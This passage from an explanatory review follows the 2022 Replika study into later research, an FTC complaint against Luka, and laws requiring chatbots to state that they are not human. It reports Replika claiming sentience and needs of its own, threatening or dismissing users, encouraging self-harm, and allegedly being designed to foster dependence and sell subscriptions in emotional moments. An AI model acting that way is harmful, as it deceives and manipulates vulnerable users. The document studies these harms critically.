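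Changes by the company are the hardest to eliminate. Luka can't promise never to alter Replika, because it may need to fix dangerous faults. Luka made the February 2023 change in response to a safety concern, and it hurt people. Companies can reduce the harm without making the chatbot less supportive. In the experiment on imagined updates, an option to go back to the old companion reduced mourning scores from 51 to 39, which was still well above the score for no change. Companies could also plan for a companion's disappearance, but Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, wrote that no platform had deliberately designed such an ending.

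These remedies would reduce the harm to dependent users but would not necessarily make fewer people dependent. A kinder and steadier chatbot might be even easier to depend on, and its users would then have more to lose if the company shut it down.

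## How later research and policy have used the study

Later papers cite the Replika study as evidence that people can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, covers 119 articles, 36 of them on dependence, and includes the study as one of four that analysed posts from online forums. The reviewers say it found signs of dependence, harmful replies, and features that may encourage dependence, such as Replika seeming to have needs of its own. They add that forum and interview studies do not establish how common dependence is or what causes it. The reviewers set out to cover only chatbots built on large language models, but the oldest posts in the Replika study describe an app that ran mostly on scripts.

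Some other papers misreport the study. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, propose new rules for AI systems that people form relationships with, and use Replika as a case. They describe the 582 posts and the idea of role-taking correctly, but they also cite the study for the claim that Italian regulators banned Replika in 2023 "after users reported emotional dependence and grief". The study can't support this, because it came out before the ban and its last posts date from April 2021. They also cite it for Replika having 25 million users by 2023 and charging $19.99 a month, but the study mentions 10 million users in 2022 and no price. A few lines later, citing no other source, they write that users treated Replika as a "secure base" and that some began to write like it. Neither finding is in the study. The journal issue's date of 2024 may have misled them about which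 events the study covered.

Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, write that users found Replika "intimate, understanding and always present", and attribute those words to the study, which does not contain them. They also write that users felt a loss when the company changed Replika, which is a fair summary. The false quotation directly follows the study's title, as if to explain why Replika was "too human". Laestadius and colleagues used that phrase to mean that it was too demanding and too emotional. Readers who relied on Bertina and Shakeri's account would miss the chatbot's neediness, which is central to the study's argument. Bertina and Shakeri also give the wrong issue and page numbers, and the reference number in their text leads to a different paper, about chatbots in Hong Kong.

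### Do companion chatbots harm people on average?

Laestadius and colleagues could not say whether Replika did its users more harm than good, and other researchers have since tried to find out. Some early evidence was encouraging. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened to these students without Replika. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports that using an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person.

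Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice for four weeks, and varied whether the conversations were about personal subjects. According to the scoping review, the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but voluntary use of the chatbot predicted worse psychosocial outcomes and more dependence. This second result is correlational, because people decided for themselves how much extra to use the chatbot, and those who were already struggling may have used it more. The trial also couldn't compare using a chatbot with using none, because everyone in it had one.

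In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. They asked about life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and sense of belonging. A later version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

People who used the app more intensively reported higher wellbeing overall. But those who gave companionship as their main reason for using it reported lower wellbeing than those who gave other reasons (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among people who used the app intensively or told the chatbot more about themselves. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use it mainly for companionship.

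The number of people who count as companionship users depends heavily on how companionship use is measured. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe it in their own words. Of the 237 people who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. The −0.48 figure therefore describes the small group who say they use the chatbot mainly for companionship, not everyone who has an affectionate conversation with one.

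The survey can't show that companionship use lowered anyone's wellbeing, since unhappy people may be more likely to seek a companion. The headline of a 2026 article from Stanford's AI institute, Stanford HAI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, goes further than the survey supports. However, if chatbots made up for missing friends, one might expect companionship use to weaken the link between having a small social network and low wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that it did.

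Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to find stronger evidence of cause and effect by following Reddit users over time. They identified people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" on r/Replika between January 2023 and February 2025. They then compared each person's Reddit posts from the year before their first post in any Replika community with those from the year after.

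The final analysis included 1,984 Replika users. The researchers matched them with three groups of other Reddit users who had previously posted in similar ways and shown similar signs of distress. One group posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, another about voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third in general forums about films and cute animals. The researchers then used software to estimate what share of each person's posts resembled those in forums about loneliness, depression or suicide.

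The share expressing loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points relative to the comparison groups, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points. Language about depression also increased. The results for anxiety depended on the comparison group and method. Replika users' writing became more focused on other people, which earlier research had linked to better wellbeing.

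These results are worrying, but they have several other possible explanations. Someone's first post about Replika may come months after they install it. People also tend to write about loneliness and love in Replika communities, so if the later posts include posts from those communities, part of the increase may be a change of subject. The period covers Luka's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023, and some people may have started posting because they were upset about it. By the paper's figures, loneliness hardly changed among Replika users. The gap opened mainly because loneliness fell in the comparison groups, so the result depends on assuming that it would otherwise have fallen among Replika users too.

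Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 people who used AI companions. Some had gained social confidence from the companions, while others had come to rely on them too much or had withdrawn from people.

Studies that follow the same people over time have differed on whether emotional distress precedes reliance on chatbots or follows it. Huang and colleagues, whose work the scoping review summarizes, followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people seemed more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, which in turn seemed to make them lonelier. Both findings could be true, since the first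 study measured dependence in adolescents and the second measured loneliness in adults.

None of this establishes that companion chatbots harm the average user. There is stronger evidence that people who use them for companionship tend to be worse off, and at least some of those people were worse off beforehand. The Replika posters described themselves similarly. The average effect could also be close to zero even if some users benefit greatly and others are seriously harmed, and the 2022 study found reports of both.

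### The complaint against Luka

In January 2025, the advocacy groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP) asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Luka. The FTC enforces the law against deceptive business practices.

In the complaint, TJLP alleges that Luka's advertising promised therapeutic benefits with no clinical evidence, misstated scientific research and used testimonials from people who did not exist. The groups also allege that Luka made Replika as human-like as possible and so deceived users into unhealthy attachments, which harmed their mental health, finances and social lives. They consider young and neurodivergent people to be at particular risk. In the TIME article *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, Chow (2025) reports the groups' claims that Replika sends users a blurred "romantic" image, offers them a paid subscription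 when they click on it, and suggests upgrading during emotional or sexual parts of a conversation.

Laestadius and colleagues had made some related criticisms in the 2022 study. They noted that companies profit when people become dependent on their chatbots, and they criticized Luka's "seemingly intentional ambiguity" about whether Replika was sentient. Members of the team had received Replika ads on social media, including one on Instagram that showed a Replika texting its user a selfie and saying it would dream about them. But the study has no evidence about fake testimonials or when Replika tried to sell subscriptions.

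Chow used the study for its most alarming examples rather than its main argument. He linked to it, accurately quoting it, when he wrote that users had reported bots encouraging "suicide, eating disorders, self-harm, or violence". He linked instead to Xie and Pentina's interviews for the claim that people were becoming addicted. He didn't mention that the posts it studied were nearly four years old by then, although Replika's software had changed a great deal since.

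Luka did not respond to TIME's requests for comment. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder, had answered similar criticisms in the *Washington Post* in 2024. She said a company can't anticipate everything people say in a chat and that better technology had brought "tremendous progress". That may be true of replies about suicide, but it doesn't address the complaint's allegation that Luka designed Replika to make people dependent.

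The complaint reached the FTC just as its leadership changed. Andrew Ferguson, the new chair, had argued in 2024 that regulators should not consider possible emotional harm from targeted advertising. In September 2025 the FTC did order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer but not Luka, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children.

The 2022 study only partly supports the complaint. Its evidence that Replika claimed to be alive and to need its users fits the allegation of deception. But many users who became attached to Replika knew it was a machine, so Luka can't have won their affection simply by tricking them into thinking it was human. The allegation is more convincing if the deception was about whether Replika had feelings.

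### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

New York and California have tried to address the problem by requiring companies to tell users that a chatbot isn't human. According to Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026), New York requires a companion chatbot to tell its users at least every three hours that it isn't human and "is unable to feel human emotion". California passed a narrower law in October 2025. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. For adults, it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake it for a human.

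Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who co-wrote the Replika study, criticized regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. According to a UW-Milwaukee press release, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they know the chatbot isn't human. Lawmakers assume that remembering this makes people less likely to become attached.

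They also think reminders could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them, so a reminder that it is safe to confide might deepen the attachment. Campos-Castillo told Higley that this would also put users' privacy at risk, because companion apps don't have the same legal duty of confidentiality as therapists.

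They also worry that reminders might distress users. Some users are comforted by a chatbot but saddened by knowing that it is artificial, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". A reminder might therefore make someone who has nobody else feel more alone. In the worst case, they warn, a user might attempt suicide to join the chatbot in its own reality. They cite a young person who expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide. Campos-Castillo also mentions two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots. Both had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community whose members try to move to alternate realities. She says it is unclear whether the community led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles led to both.

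The evidence for these harms is thin. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo infer them from research on attachment and from a few deaths, but those cases don't show that a reminder contributed. The argument that reminders are useless is also hard to reconcile with the argument that they are dangerous. If users already know that a chatbot isn't human and a reminder changes nothing, it shouldn't make them confide more or feel lonelier either. The two arguments could be compatible if a reminder brings a known fact to mind at a painful moment, but then it might also help some people step back.

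In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real* (2026), Laestadius told Kokal of the Milwaukee radio station WUWM that interrupting a conversation with a reminder could also be harmful, because Replika users found it especially distressing when the chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion. But the posts she and her colleagues analysed describe Replika threatening people, dismissing their problems or turning cold, which is very different from a calm notice that it is software. One user who thought their Replika hated them was relieved to learn that a software update was to blame.

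There is also a case for reminding users that a chatbot isn't human, which an expert panel of the American Psychological Association recommended in a health advisory on AI. Some people in the Replika study lost sight of this fact, and Laestadius and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers of mental health chatbots have an ethical duty to tell users they are talking to an AI. If reminders do no harm, there is little reason not to include them, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo dispute that they are harmless.

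Laestadius still objects to Luka's ambiguity about sentience, to which the 2022 study attributed some of the harm. She told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie about its status, and that marketing which leaves the matter unclear should be illegal. This is consistent with the 2026 paper, since one can want to ban a chatbot from claiming to be alive and still doubt that interrupting it every three hours will help. A ban would also address the 2022 findings more directly. If Replika says all evening that it is lonely without its user, one notice to the contrary may have little effect.

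Knowing that a chatbot isn't human is different from knowing that it can't feel. The user who asked whether deleting a Replika was unethical, for example, was worried about its feelings. Laestadius told Kokal that people can know something isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". The evidence that users already know they are talking to a chatbot therefore counts more against the first half of New York's notice, that the chatbot isn't human, than against the second, that it can't feel. Some users found it harder to leave Replika because they believed it had feelings, so telling them that it has none might help, at least if they don't read it in the middle of a crisis.

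An experiment could compare the effects of telling some users only that the chatbot isn't human and others only that it can't feel, at different points in their conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want more research on the wording and timing of such reminders, and expect them to do less harm in less emotional conversations. But Laestadius told Kokal that researchers would have trouble reproducing a real crisis in a laboratory or getting ethical approval to study one. She would like chatbot companies to give researchers access to their data and commit to publishing the findings, whatever they are.
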